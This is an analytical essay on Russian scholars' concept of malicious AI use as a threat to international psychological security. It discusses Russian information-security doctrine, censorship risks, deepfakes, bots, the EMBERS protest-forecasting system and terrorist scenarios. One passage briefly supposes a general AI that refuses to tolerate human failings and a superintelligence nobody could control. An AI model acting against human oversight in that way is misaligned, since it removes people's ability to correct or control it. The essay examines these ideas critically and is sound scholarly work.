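# Bazarkina and Pashentsev on the malicious use of AI as a threat to international psychological security

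## The authors, their articles and the definition of international psychological security

Darya Bazarkina and Evgeny Pashentsev are Russian scholars of political communication and security. Since 2019 they have written, together and separately, about the malicious use of artificial intelligence (MUAI) as a threat to what they call international psychological security (IPS), which roughly means the protection of relations between states from harmful psychological influence. They have in mind cases such as a forged video of a prime minister that brings two countries closer to war. They introduced the idea in *Russia in Global Affairs*, a Russian foreign-policy journal, in 2019. A year later they applied it in the same journal to the BRICS countries, then Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa.

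### The authors and the order of their work

Bazarkina is a political scientist who worked on terrorism, and on how terrorists and governments communicate, well before she wrote about AI. Her profile at the Institute of Europe, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, lists a 2010 book on the Red Army Faction, the West German far-left group, and a 2013 book on communication in terrorism and counter-terrorism in the European Union. When the first article came out, she was a professor at the Russian Presidential Academy of National Economy and Public Administration, a state university in Moscow, and a senior researcher at St Petersburg State University. Her main post is now at the Institute of Europe, and she signed a 2025 article as a leading research fellow there.

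Pashentsev is a historian. In 2019 he was a leading researcher at the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy and a senior researcher at St Petersburg State University. In 2024 he signed his work as chief researcher at the academy and professor at the university. The Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), a Moscow think tank, names only the university in the author line of *Malicious Use of AI and Challenges to Psychological Security*, so it is unclear whether he still holds the academy post. He also directs the International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting, an association of researchers that dates from 2002. The center has published several of the pair's books and reports, and its older titles include one on Hugo Chávez and psychological warfare in Venezuela.

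Bazarkina and Pashentsev studied propaganda, terrorism and psychological warfare before they took up AI, which helps explain why they mostly treat it as something that strengthens "traditional" levers of influence on the public. Their papers at a November 2020 panel in St Petersburg approached the subject from different directions. *Challenges for international psychological security with use of artificial intelligence*, an account of the panel by the Latin American news agency ALAI, reports that Bazarkina spoke about *Kybernetiq*, a terrorist magazine on technology, and the readers it might recruit, and that Pashentsev argued the prospect of human-level AI could unsettle public opinion long before anyone built it. Both also work for Russian state institutions. That does not make their articles official policy, but it is relevant when a case involves Russia or its rivals.

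The joint work on AI starts with *Artificial Intelligence and New Threats to International Psychological Security* (Bazarkina and Pashentsev, 2019), published in the journal's first issue of that year. The article on the BRICS countries followed in the fourth issue of 2020, and the two also edited a book on terrorism and advanced technologies with Greg Simons that year. Pashentsev then wrote two reports on expert opinion, *Experts on the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) and a second published in December 2022. According to the Diplomatic Academy (2023), Russian and Vietnamese research bodies jointly funded the project that produced the second report. Also in 2022, the pair contributed a chapter on MUAI against government and political institutions to a Routledge volume on regulation. Pashentsev edited the *Palgrave Handbook of Malicious Use of AI and Psychological Security*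 in 2023 and coordinated a report on the enlarged BRICS group in April 2024. *Regulating the Risks Associated with Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which compares the US, the EU and China, followed later in 2024, with Ekaterina Mikhalevich, of the oil company Gazprom Neft and St Petersburg State University, as third author. The most recent of these works is Bazarkina's *Right-Wing Terrorism in the European Union* (2025), in which she expects far-right propagandists to increasingly use generative AI.

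Bazarkina and Pashentsev belong to Research MUAI, an international group of researchers who study the threats that MUAI poses to IPS. In June 2019 the Diplomatic Academy hosted a seminar on AI and IPS. In their final document, which ALAI published as *International psychological security* (2019), the participants called for an international research centre and announced a working group. Research MUAI, which Pashentsev coordinates, dates from the same year and is probably that working group under its permanent name. In his introduction to the International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting's *Malicious Use of AI and Challenges to Psychological Security of BRICS Countries* (2024), he describes how researchers from seven countries cooperated and produced dozens of articles, leading up to the handbook.

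The number of publications is a poor measure of how widely other scholars have taken up the idea. In the same introduction, Pashentsev names six studies of MUAI and psychological security in BRICS countries, and Bazarkina wrote or co-wrote four of them.

### What "malicious use of AI" means

The phrase "malicious use of AI" became common through *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report that Miles Brundage and colleagues published in February 2018. Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge helped to write it. CSER says in *How to respond to the potential malicious uses of artificial intelligence?* (2019) that the report's purpose was to assess how criminals, terrorists and rogue states could misuse AI over the following five years, and how to prevent it. Brundage and colleagues sorted the threats into three domains: digital (attacks on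 computer systems, such as automated hacking), physical (attacks with drones, vehicles and other machines) and political (mass surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked video).

Bazarkina and Pashentsev took the term and two examples from this report. The first is the "reorientation" of commercial systems, such as a terrorist using a delivery drone to carry explosives. The second is an attack that autonomous machines carry out far from the attacker, perhaps long after the attacker has set it up. Both examples come from the physical domain, and Bazarkina and Pashentsev add the psychological consequences themselves. They suggest that a run of disasters could produce international media hype, and that the surprise of a remote attack could destabilise relations between states.

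Bazarkina and Pashentsev do not cite Brundage and colleagues on propaganda or faked video, which is odd, since the two works are most alike there. The final document of the June seminar goes further and describes earlier research as having touched only on the "political, digital, military, and physical aspects" of MUAI. The 2018 report has no separate psychological domain, but it covers persuasion and deception under politics. The Russian authors added a separate heading for these threats, which were already in the literature, and a focus on how they affect relations between states.

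In 2019 the authors used the term MUAI without defining it. Pashentsev defined it in the 2024 report as an "intentional antisocial action" in explicit or implicit form. Its perpetrators range from individual criminals to powerful interest groups and corrupt state institutions. Because the action must be intentional, accidents such as a crash caused by a failed navigation system are not MUAI, even if they frighten many people.

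"Antisocial" is harder to apply, because calling an action antisocial requires a view about what is good for society. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues counted a practice as malicious if someone intended it to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. That definition is loose, but it at least lets one identify a victim and examine their security. Suppose a police force uses face recognition to find the organisers of a protest. This looks malicious under the 2018 definition, because the police mean to make particular people less secure, but under Pashentsev's it depends on whether one thinks the police or the protesters are acting against society.

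### From a person's need for security to relations between states

Bazarkina and Pashentsev start their definition of international psychological security (IPS) with the individual. They draw on the American psychologist Abraham Maslow, who believed that the need for security becomes prominent once people have met their basic physiological needs. People want protection, stability, good health, confidence about the future and a safe society, and they prefer certainty to uncertainty.

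Security in Maslow's sense is a feeling, which a psychologist can try to measure. The 1945 work that the authors cite comes from a project in which Maslow and his colleagues developed a clinical test of how secure or insecure a person feels.

The next source is G. V. Grachev's 1998 Russian book on the "information and psychological security of the person". Grachev defines psychological security as the protection of the individual, group and public psyche, and of social bodies of every size, from information that causes "dysfunctional social processes". Unlike Maslow, Grachev treats security as being protected, regardless of how anyone feels, and extends it to whole societies. The definition still allows a rough test of harm, because an observer could look for the dysfunction.

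In 2013, V. A. Barishpolets defined national psychological security as the protection of citizens, groups, large associations and the whole population of a country from "negative psychological influences". This definition leaves out Grachev's reference to social dysfunction and relies on the word "negative" instead.

Bazarkina and Pashentsev themselves extend the concept from the nation to relations between states, calling it international psychological security (IPS). They list several existing works on psychology and international security, including Christopher Fettweis's *Psychology of a Superpower* (2018), but write that "we have not found studies that would define IPS". They define it as "protection of international relations from negative information and psychological influences", which they link to a range of "factors of international development".

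This last step is bigger than the ones before it. A person has a mind, and it makes some sense to speak of the mind of a crowd or a public, but relations between states do not have one. The definition must therefore be about either the minds of the people who conduct and follow foreign policy or the stability of the relations themselves. The authors never choose between the two, though the sentence after their definition suggests they mean stability. The difference matters in practice because a propaganda campaign might frighten millions of people without affecting any treaty or embassy, or it might mislead a single minister and start a war.

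### The wording of 2019

Among the "factors of international development", the authors single out targeted efforts to destabilise the international situation. Those who make such efforts may be state, non-state or supranational actors, so an intelligence service, a terrorist organisation and a bloc of states all qualify. Four pairs of adjectives describe the destabilisation. The authors do not explain them, but the plain sense is clear enough:

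- partial or complete: whether some relations suffer or the whole system does;
- local or global: how much of the world it touches;
- short-term or long-term: how long it lasts;
- latent or open: whether the targets can see that it is happening.

The pairs do not narrow the definition, because every combination of them counts. If an unknown person forged a recording that soured one trade negotiation for a week, the result would be partial, local, short-term and latent, and it would still fall under the definition. So would a campaign that set off a world war. An analyst can use the pairs to describe an incident afterwards, but not to decide whether it was serious enough to matter.

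The last element of the definition is the actors' aim, which is to gain "competitive advantages", possibly even through the enemy's physical elimination. This aim fits rival states better than the "techno-religious maniacs" whom Bazarkina and Pashentsev imagine elsewhere in the article. That group wants to wipe out humanity, and it is hard to say what competitive advantage it would gain. The definition can still cover this case, because the authors say only that the harmful factors "include" targeted efforts to gain advantage. But this wording also leaves room for untargeted influences, such as an economic crisis or an epidemic, which also affect how nations see one another. The authors do not say where such influences stop being a matter for IPS.

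Later versions of the definition changed little, keeping the four pairs and the competitive aim. The June 2019 seminar document refers to "any" negative influences and to both "tangible and intangible" factors, which widens an already wide definition. In 2024 Pashentsev dropped the word "information", leaving only "negative psychological influences". He also clarified the grammar, so that IPS expressly includes protection from targeted efforts at destabilisation. Maslow remained the starting point in both the 2024 report and a 2023 article on personal data in Russia that Pashentsev and Blekanov wrote with others.

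### What counts as "negative"

The authors do not explain in any of these versions when an influence is negative, though most of the definition depends on that word. They give no threshold and no indicator that a researcher could track from year to year. Maslow had a test for individuals, but the authors offer nothing comparable for relations between states, so a claim that IPS has worsened is hard to confirm or refute.

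The definition also gives no way to decide whose point of view to take when states disagree about what is harmful. In the passage after it, Bazarkina and Pashentsev give economic sanctions as an example of harmful influence in hybrid warfare, the mixture of military, economic and psychological pressure that states put on one another. They write that sanctions are meant to damage an economy and also to weaken target groups' readiness to resist. This fairly describes the purpose of many sanctions, but a government that imposes them on an invader would say that it is defending international stability.

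The seminar document comes nearest to an answer. It accepts that the systems of psychological warfare can serve "social and protective purposes" as well as "selfish anti-social interests", and treats the latter as the danger. On this view, the same message could be protective from one sender and harmful from another, so an analyst would have to judge the sender's motives before classifying it. That is difficult because governments rarely admit to selfish motives.

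The definition also does not depend on whether the information is true. A genuine recording of a minister insulting an ally could damage an alliance as much as a forged one, and the definition would cover it too if a rival leaked it for advantage.

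## How the concept relates to Russian ideas of information security

Bazarkina and Pashentsev's definition concerns influences on people, so a broadcast can threaten security even if nobody hacks a computer. Western writing on cybersecurity rarely treats a message itself as a security threat, but Russian state policy has done so since at least 2000, under the heading of information security.

### Networks and minds in one policy

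In English, "cybersecurity" usually means protecting computers, networks and data from intrusion, theft and damage. Information security in the Russian sense includes this and also protecting people, society and the state from harmful content. If hackers break into a news agency's website and post a false story about a failing bank, both terms cover the break-in. If the agency's own editor publishes the same story, there is no breach for a cybersecurity team to fix, but a Russian security official could still treat the story as a threat.

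Kamusella (2026), in *The Doctrine of Information Security of the Russian Federation*, traces Russia's information security policy partly to the First Chechen War of 1994–1996. Independent and foreign journalists exposed the army's failures and the civilian deaths, and many officials concluded that Russia had lost the "information war" despite its far stronger forces. In September 2000 Vladimir Putin approved the first Information Security Doctrine. It listed technical threats to telecommunications alongside disinformation about Russia abroad, illicit influence on public consciousness and threats to the country's "spiritual revival".

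Putin approved a second Doctrine, Decree 646, on 5 December 2016. Its "information sphere" covers information itself, websites, networks, the organisations that produce and process information, and the rules that govern all of these. According to Kamusella, it gives more weight than the first Doctrine to critical infrastructure and to Russia's dependence on foreign technology. It also deals at length with foreign "information-psychological" influence on political and social stability. The Doctrine states official views, so it guides later laws but does not itself create crimes or penalties.

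The policy thus has technical and psychological parts, which Russian military thinking combines. In 2011 the Defence Ministry defined information war as covering both attacks on information systems and mass psychological influence intended to destabilise a society.

Russian and Western approaches differ in degree. Western governments also worry about foreign propaganda, and the US State Department published a report on Russian disinformation in 2020, but many of them separate this work from defending networks. Russian officials also use narrower terms when they mean networks. *Putin: Cyberthreats Are Reaching a New Level* (Latukhina, 2026) describes an October meeting on information security at which Putin spoke of "cyberthreats" to transport, the economy and public administration.

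### The draft of a new Doctrine

Russia's Security Council, which coordinates security policy, is working on a replacement for the 2016 Doctrine. Dmitry Gribkov, an aide to the council's secretary, described the draft at Infoforum-2026, a Russian conference on information security. According to *Russia considers email, smartphones, and satellite internet to be "security threats"*, an article on the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, the purpose of information security under the draft is to strengthen sovereignty. The draft defines sovereignty as a state's ability to build and run its own information infrastructure, and to manage its information resources and use them in domestic and foreign policy.

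The technical half is prominent in these accounts. The Robert Lansing Institute writes in *Russia's digital sovereignty doctrine* that the draft describes Western phones, email services and satellite internet as instruments of "destructive information-technical influence". The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine adds in *The kremlin Is Preparing a New Doctrine of Digital Control* (2026) that the new version will extend state oversight to AI, though this account comes from a country at war with Russia.

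The 2016 Doctrine was probably still in force in late 2026. Kamusella, whose account runs to 21 August, describes no later one. Neither the Kremlin's *Meeting with Members of the Security Council* (2026), a notice of a July session on information security and new technologies, nor Latukhina in October mentions a new Doctrine. It is easy to confuse the Doctrine with the draft doctrine on cybercrime that Russia's digital ministry published in July, as Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported in *Digital Ministry Presents Draft Doctrine on Combating Cybercrime* (2026), or with the new edition of the broader National Security Strategy that the Security Council plans for 2027, according to RIA Novosti's *Security Council Describes Preparation of a New Security Strategy* (2026).

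### Psychological security as one branch

In their 2020 article on the BRICS countries, Bazarkina and Pashentsev call psychological security "a separate area of information security". They acknowledge that information security is the broader concept but set most of it aside. They consider attacks on information infrastructure only for their effect on people's minds. If hackers cut the power to a city, Bazarkina and Pashentsev would ask whether the residents panicked and whom they blamed, and leave the question of which systems failed to network engineers. On this approach, a secret theft of military plans hardly matters until someone finds out about it, though it would alarm any cybersecurity agency.

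Bazarkina and Pashentsev illustrate what information security protects against by quoting the 2016 Doctrine on influences that undermine "historical foundations and patriotic traditions" connected with defending the country. They do not define "negative" elsewhere, and this example, borrowed from the state, is troubling because it could easily cover a historian who documents crimes by the Soviet army.

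Bazarkina and Pashentsev's research on AI also began as work on information security. In 2018 they joined a group from Moscow and St Petersburg for the project "Innovative Methodologies for Ensuring Information Security of the Russian Federation". Pashentsev described its aims that year in a talk at the Foreign Ministry, which ALAI published as *Artificial Intelligence and Issues of National and International Psychological Security*. St Petersburg University supported the project, and Pashentsev hoped that it and related grants would bring in about 60 million roubles by 2021. The main objective was to counter "destructive information and psychological impact on the individual, society, and the state", the same three things the Doctrine sets out to protect.

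The method used technical tools for a psychological purpose, combining the two halves of information security. The researchers planned to build fuzzy cognitive maps, which are diagrams of causes and effects with a strength assigned to each link, and to train neural networks on texts and social media. The system would identify threats to public consciousness, forecast how a situation might develop and assess it against the interests of whichever state the operator chose.

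Julien Nocetti, a French specialist on Russian digital policy, cites both authors in *The Outsider* (2020). He finds that Russian debates on AI mostly resemble Western ones, but that some Russians see AI mainly as a security matter. In his reading, they regard malign uses of AI as a modernisation of information and psychological warfare that brings Russia opportunities as well as risks. The abstract of Bazarkina and Pashentsev's 2019 article gives this some support, as it calls for research into how AI can strengthen "traditional" levers of influence on public consciousness and counter MUAI. This could mean that researchers should understand such influence or that they should help to exercise it.

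### What the English terms leave out

The English translations omit much of this background. In Russian, Bazarkina and Pashentsev usually use the term *informatsionno-psikhologicheskaya bezopasnost*, or "information-psychological security". St Petersburg University lists the 2019 article under a Russian title that contains this term, although the English title has only "psychological security". Research MUAI's Russian name also contains the longer term.

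The English term "psychological security" sounds as if it came from psychology, and Bazarkina and Pashentsev's references to Maslow strengthen that impression. Russian readers also associate "information-psychological" with official documents, where it is paired with "information-technical". The Russian adjective points to influence through information. The English term is broader in one respect, because it can also cover events such as an earthquake, which can damage people's sense of security without anyone sending them a message.

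Translation also explains why Pashentsev's 2024 definition of IPS looks narrower than the original. It omits the word "information", almost certainly as a choice of English style. The Russian edition of the same report, *Malicious Use of AI and Challenges to Information-Psychological Security in BRICS Countries* (2024), still has "information-psychological influences". S. A. Sebekin translated the introduction from English, and Bazarkina and Pashentsev, who were both on the Russian edition's editorial board, presumably approved the wording.

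The 2019 English wording, "information and psychological influences", can be misread as naming two kinds of influence, the first of which might include the theft or corruption of data. The Russian compound describes a single kind, which acts on the mind through information. That reading fits the authors' decision in 2020 to leave the technical side to others.

### Colleagues and Russia's case at the United Nations

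Other researchers have reintroduced the technical side. Pantserev, who wrote a 2019 conference paper with Bazarkina and Pashentsev, published a chapter on malicious AI with Golubev in 2021. They argue that growing dependence on intelligent systems leaves a country's critical infrastructure "extremely vulnerable" to attack, and that this vulnerability threatens people's psychological and information security. A. N. Raikov, an engineer who wrote the preface to the Russian edition of the 2024 report, emphasizes the mind. He calls threats to information-psychological security the most dangerous factor in the development of communities and countries, and he thinks the present limits of AI help to contain them.

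The most ambitious extension is legal. Roumate (2020), in *Mechanisms of Advanced International Psychological Security in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reviews existing international instruments and finds them too weak or too narrow:

- The OECD's principles on AI are not binding, and only 40 countries had adopted them. They deal with the safety of AI systems but neglect what malicious use could do to IPS.
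- The Charter of Human Rights and Principles for the Internet, which a coalition of campaigners drew up, has no legal force.
- The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention is binding, but it covers only cybercrime, and 65 countries had ratified it.

Roumate, who heads a research institute in Marrakech, therefore proposes writing IPS into the UN Charter. She worries that AI strengthens transnational corporations at the expense of states, and she wants states to take responsibility for IPS. She also calls fully autonomous weapons the most dangerous current threat to IPS, which stretches the concept a long way, since such weapons kill people directly. She never defines IPS, although a Charter amendment would need a definition that governments could agree on. The amendment would also need ratification by two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, so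 her proposal is unlikely to succeed.

The concept resembles Russia's diplomacy on information security. In 1998 Russia proposed a UN General Assembly resolution on information technology and international security, which the Assembly adopted without a vote. Kamusella recounts that Russia has since pressed for binding rules between states that emphasise sovereignty, non-interference and a strong role for governments. Russia's clearest success is the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the Assembly adopted in December 2024, though the final text was a compromise among many states.

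IPS suits this campaign because it treats harmful content as a problem between states, which a treaty could address. In 2020 Bazarkina and Pashentsev also recommended that the BRICS countries set up a joint working group on MUAI, which could study the use of AI to interfere in members' internal affairs. A government that wanted to restrict foreign broadcasts could use their concept to argue its case, though none of this shows that anyone commissioned their work.

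### The censorship objection

The main objection to the concept is that a government can suppress criticism and call it defence once content counts as a security threat. Kamusella sees this risk in the Doctrine, because the state decides which information is reliable and which influence is destabilising. He cites Gavin Wilde of the Carnegie Endowment, who finds that Russian strategic documents often do not clearly distinguish foreign attack from domestic political weakness. As a result, protest, journalism and hacking can all look like parts of one threat.

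Russian law strengthens the objection. Since March 2022 people have faced criminal charges for spreading what the state deems knowingly false information about the armed forces. Rules from 2025 penalise deliberate searches for "extremist" material. A March 2026 proposal would restrict foreign AI systems, including ChatGPT and Claude, to protect "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". *For Russia, AI and "Traditional Values" are Part of the Same Security Logic* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) links the proposal to military writing that has treated values as a battlefield since at least 2014. Kamusella is more careful about causes and warns that a law can be consistent with the Doctrine without resulting from it, a caution that applies even more strongly to the work of two academics, Bazarkina and Pashentsev.

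In 2019, Bazarkina and Pashentsev rejected perception management, or planned efforts to influence how an audience sees events, when it serves corrupt elites. Pashentsev had made a similar point in his Foreign Ministry talk, where he blamed "self-serving internal or external elites" for damage to psychological security. Both statements could apply to a country's own rulers. In 2020, Bazarkina and Pashentsev wrote that open public discussion becomes more important as AI spreads, and that society needs differing opinions about technology. They also cited a BRICS declaration that condemned mass surveillance and defended privacy.

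The Foreign Ministry talk was an obvious place to develop this answer, since the round table was about freedom of expression in the digital environment. In the published extracts, Pashentsev never discusses freedom of expression. He does warn that governments' tools against crime and terrorism can upset political life and become weapons of psychological warfare, citing an EU project to detect lies at the border and a US-funded system that forecasts unrest in Latin America. He also concedes that people may have good reasons to protest even when someone has provoked them. But he then presents the plan to scan social media for threats to public consciousness and suggests no limit on what a government could do with the results.

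Bazarkina and Pashentsev also treated criticism unevenly in 2020. When a law allowed Moscow to experiment with AI, some Russian media warned about privacy, and one outlet compared the scheme to a concentration camp. Bazarkina and Pashentsev took the reaction as a sign of possible "negative campaigns" against Russian and Chinese AI. They recommended that the authorities inform citizens better and did not call for a ban. Yet they described China's ban on AI-made "fake news" without asking who decides what is fake, and objected when Google lowered the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in its search results.

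Their answer therefore shows that they do not openly advocate censorship, but it does little to prevent a censor from using their concept. They condemn corrupt elites without saying who may judge whether an elite is corrupt. Because IPS covers true information as well as false, it also does not protect a Russian who posts evidence that soldiers killed civilians. A reader of Bazarkina and Pashentsev could apply the term "antisocial actor" to that person as easily as to the prosecutors who bring charges under the 2022 law.

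## The 2019 article's threat scales, terrorist scenarios and evidence

Bazarkina and Pashentsev's main hypothesis is that MUAI raises threats to IPS to a "qualitatively new level", and near the end of the 2019 article they write that their study "confirms our hypothesis". This is a strong claim because it suggests that AI allows some kind of harm that propagandists and terrorists could not do before, rather than only making propaganda cheaper or faster. Bazarkina and Pashentsev never say what evidence would distinguish a new kind of harm from more of the same.

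Bazarkina and Pashentsev use system analysis to study the role of AI across the whole field of security, scenario analysis to imagine attacks and work through their consequences, and case analysis to examine individual malicious uses. In the scenario analysis, they draw historical analogies to make their judgements more objective. These methods can establish that an attack is conceivable and how it might unfold, but not that AI has changed the level of threat. That would require comparing AI-enabled attacks and propaganda with those that came before AI, and they make no such comparison.

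### Five scales and one forged video

Bazarkina and Pashentsev propose five scales for classifying MUAI. The range of the scales is clear from one of their examples, a forged video in which Israel's prime minister discusses plans to seize the Temple Mount and the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem. The grades below are for 2019.

| Scale | Possible grades | Grade for the forged video | What the authors leave open |
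|---|---|---|---|
| Implementability | Current practice; existing but unused capability; future capability; unknown risk | Current practice or unused capability | Whether hobbyists' fake videos of leaders are the same practice as a forgery meant to start a crisis |
| Territory | Local; regional; global | Regional or global | Whether to count where people watch the video or where violence follows |
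| Degree of damage | Insignificant; significant; major; catastrophic | Any of the four | How many deaths, or how much diplomatic harm, separates one grade from the next |
| Speed of propagation | Slow; fast; rapid | Fast or rapid | Whether "rapid" means minutes, hours or days |
| Form of propagation | Open; hidden | Both | Whether a public video with a secret author is open or hidden |

The scales rule out some grades for the video, which is not a future capability and would not spread slowly. But two careful analysts could grade it differently on every scale without either being wrong. Bazarkina and Pashentsev do not grade the threats on their own list, so there is no worked example to follow.

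Implementability is the most useful of the five because it separates what people already do from what they might do. Its grades need dates, though, because a possible use can become a current one. In his summary of a 2022 expert survey, Pashentsev cites several cases in which criminals used deepfakes to trick companies into sending them money, so this was current practice by then. The "unknown risk" grade can only remind readers to expect surprises, since any risk that could be named as an example would already be known.

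### The list of threats

In the first three mechanisms on the list, the psychological harm follows from physical harm. Terrorists might take over an AI-run system, such as one managing a large city's transport, and cause both casualties and panic. The authors' technical example is DeepLocker, an IBM demonstration program that conceals its malicious purpose until it reaches a chosen victim. This is evidence that attackers could hide such software, but weak evidence that they could seize a transport network. The two examples the authors took from Brundage and colleagues are repurposed commercial drones and vehicles, and remote attacks by autonomous machines.

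The other mechanisms work through information. Deepfakes could provoke financial panic, a trade war or a shooting war. Bazarkina and Pashentsev add that if forgeries become common enough, people may stop trusting genuine recordings. Of the harms on the list, this is probably the most likely to be a new kind, because a politician could dismiss a real video as fake even if nobody had forged anything.

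"Fake people" are realistic portraits of people who do not exist. The chip company Nvidia had recently published a neural network that could generate them in high resolution. Bazarkina and Pashentsev suggest that someone could use such a portrait to invent a celebrity's illegitimate child. Because the face is invented, sceptics cannot expose the fake by finding an original photograph.

Bots can exploit agenda setting, people's tendency to think a subject is important because they see it often. Bazarkina and Pashentsev report that bots made up over half of online traffic in 2016, but not all of these were malicious, since search engines also use bots to index the web. They write that sentiment analysis, which finds emotionally loaded words in texts to work out the writer's opinion, "can be a very effective tool" in psychological warfare. However, they give no example of anyone using it that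 way, and detecting a population's anger is not enough to direct it.

The most speculative idea comes from two Russian writers, Larina and Ovchinskiy, who imagine "synthetic information products", built from modules like malicious software, that would drive many people into depression and then prompt them to take particular actions. Bazarkina and Pashentsev introduce the idea with "it can be imagined" and offer no evidence that anyone could build such products.

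### EMBERS and prognostic weapons

Prognostic weapons are the most original item on the list. Bazarkina and Pashentsev define them as predictive analytics that let someone "correct the future from the present" in their own interests and against the "objective interests" of the target. Their example is EMBERS, a forecasting system that began work in 2012 with funding from IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence services. They write that it processed about five million messages a day and delivered more than 50 forecasts of civil unrest for the next 30 days.

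Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues (2014), in *'Beating the news' with EMBERS*, explain how the system worked in ten Latin American countries. Five models made separate forecasts:

- The planned-protest model searched news and social media for phrases such as "plan to strike" in the same sentence as a future date.
- The volume model fed counts of protest-related words, exchange rates and other indicators into a regression.
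- The query-expansion model started with a few words such as "protest" and learned from Twitter which other words went with them.
- The cascade model tracked how a topic spread from one Twitter user to the next.
- The baseline model assumed that recent patterns of protest would continue.

Another program merged the results and discarded duplicates and weak warnings. About 40 warnings a day remained, each with a date, a city, a reason, the group likely to protest and a probability.

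MITRE, an independent organisation, checked the warnings against newspaper reports. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports that in the system's third year, 87% of warnings matched a real event and the system caught 79% of recorded events. The average lead time was 9.76 days. These are good results, but lead time is counted to the day a newspaper reported the protest, so a warning could count as a success even if the protest had already begun.

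EMBERS missed the start of Brazil's huge protests in June 2013, though it caught their later growth. In March 2015 it underestimated another wave of protests there, partly because its developers had translated its rules for reading dates from Spanish into Portuguese, and the translated rules worked badly. It also missed the size of a one-day surge in Mexico, probably in part because it could not read the date in a hashtag. Muthiah and colleagues conclude that forecasters may never foresee the beginnings of truly unexpected events.

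About 68% of EMBERS's warnings during the 2013 protests in Brazil came from its planned-protest model. Much of its forecasting therefore consisted of reading public announcements efficiently, which is useful to a government but hardly a weapon. To "correct the future", an attacker would also need a way to change what people do and a reliable idea of how they would react, and EMBERS provided neither. Muthiah and colleagues accept that governments could abuse such forecasts, but argue that a government could also use them to address a grievance before people protest. Under Bazarkina and Pashentsev's definition, the difference between these two uses depends on the target's "objective interests", but they do not say who determines those interests.

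### General AI as it looked in 2019

In 2019 Bazarkina and Pashentsev wrote that the only AI that existed was narrow AI, which is good at a single task such as chess or translation. For forecasts they relied on a survey by Grace and colleagues, in which 352 machine-learning researchers gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans within 45 years and a 10% chance of doing so within nine. Respondents in Asia expected this in 30 years and those in North America in 74.

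Bazarkina and Pashentsev then speculated about AI at the human level and beyond. A general AI might refuse to tolerate human failings such as war and pollution, or "reactionary or militaristic circles" might control the laboratory that built it. They thought nobody could control a superintelligence, but they also considered a more modest outcome in which AI remains a powerful machine that acts only on command. Their worry about who controls the laboratory is still reasonable, but their picture of AI as a set of single-purpose tools is out of date. Pashentsev had begun to revise it by his 2022 survey, in which he pointed to Gato, a DeepMind system that could perform more than 600 tasks.

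### How an attack becomes an international crisis

The second half of the 2019 article concerns terrorists. In the first scenario, they use sentiment analysis and chatbots to select and deceive victims in several countries. In the second, they use forecasts to schedule an attack during unrest, then use bots to shape how the public understands the attack.

Both scenarios become international when the terrorists falsely blame the killings on a government, perhaps one allied with the victims' own, and support the claim with deepfakes. Leaders have little time to check the claim and may respond rashly, even with military force. Rivalry between states, economic crisis and distrust of institutions make this easier.

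Working through the scenarios helps show where a defender could intervene, because they depend on four steps. The attack has to succeed, the false claim has to look credible, leaders have to believe it before their intelligence services disprove it, and they have to respond with force. If, purely for illustration, each step had a 50% chance of happening, all four would happen about one time in sixteen. Bazarkina and Pashentsev give no probabilities and cite no past terrorist case in which all four happened. They write that terrorists have already used "AI mechanisms" and give drones as an example, but a person can fly a drone by remote control without AI.

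### The defences and their cost

Bazarkina and Pashentsev propose that security services counter the first scenario by using AI to check whether public events are real and who is organising them. Genuine events might receive a virtual certificate that anyone with an invitation could look up. This would help people recognise a fake meeting, but it would also give the security services a register of political organisers. Opposition groups might reasonably prefer not to be on it, and people who gathered spontaneously would have no certificate.

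Bazarkina and Pashentsev also suggest that AI could track people's movements in dangerous areas, or detect when they leave their everyday routes. They say that this monitoring "should not be active", to avoid infringing on people's rights and freedoms when they are not under threat. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because software can only detect an unusual journey if it already has a record of the usual ones, so much of the loss of privacy comes before any threat appears.

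For the second scenario, they recommend that states and international agencies use predictive analytics to prevent unrest through timely social and economic measures. They also want governments to explain the terrorists' real aims and to integrate people of different religions through joint projects. AI would help produce more counter-terrorist material and make it more attractive, or sometimes even "shocking".

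Averkin, Bazarkina and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Psychological Security*, a conference paper that Pantserev and Pashentsev also signed, propose a more technical defence. They want decision-support systems that combine neural networks with fuzzy cognitive maps, the diagrams of weighted causes and effects that Pashentsev had described in his Foreign Ministry talk, and the "method of hierarchies". In a typical fuzzy cognitive map, each factor has a value, and the computer repeatedly updates it from the factors that influence it:

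new value of factor *i* = *f*(sum of *w<sub>ji</sub>* × current value of factor *j*)

Here *w<sub>ji</sub>* is the strength of *j*'s influence on *i*, and *f* keeps the result within a fixed range. A rumour about a bank might have a weight of +0.8 on withdrawals, and an official denial might have a weight of −0.4. An analyst could then test whether an early denial prevents a run on the bank. The method of hierarchies is probably the well-known technique of breaking a decision into criteria and comparing the options in pairs.

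The result depends heavily on the weights. If the designers assume that foreign broadcasts cause protests but low wages do not, the map will favour action against the broadcasts. This is a real risk because the paper lists terrorists and criminals alongside the strategists of "colour revolutions", a common Russian term for uprisings that Moscow blames on the West. The same map could also help an attacker choose the most damaging rumour.

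### What the experts thought

The discussion section of the 2019 article gives a reason to doubt its hypothesis. Bazarkina and Pashentsev write there that people's perception of a crisis "remains largely the same" and that new technology may speed crises up and extend their scale. Greater speed and scale are differences of degree. The best argument for the hypothesis is that enough speed becomes a difference in kind once leaders have no time to think, but Bazarkina and Pashentsev would need to show that this happens.

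In 2021 Pashentsev listed eight possible advantages of AI in psychological operations. He judged that AI had already delivered two, the volume of information and the speed of producing and spreading it. The other six, including believability, emotional force and prediction, were still in development. He and Bazarkina had declared their hypothesis confirmed two years earlier, but by his 2021 assessment the gains so far were mainly quantitative.

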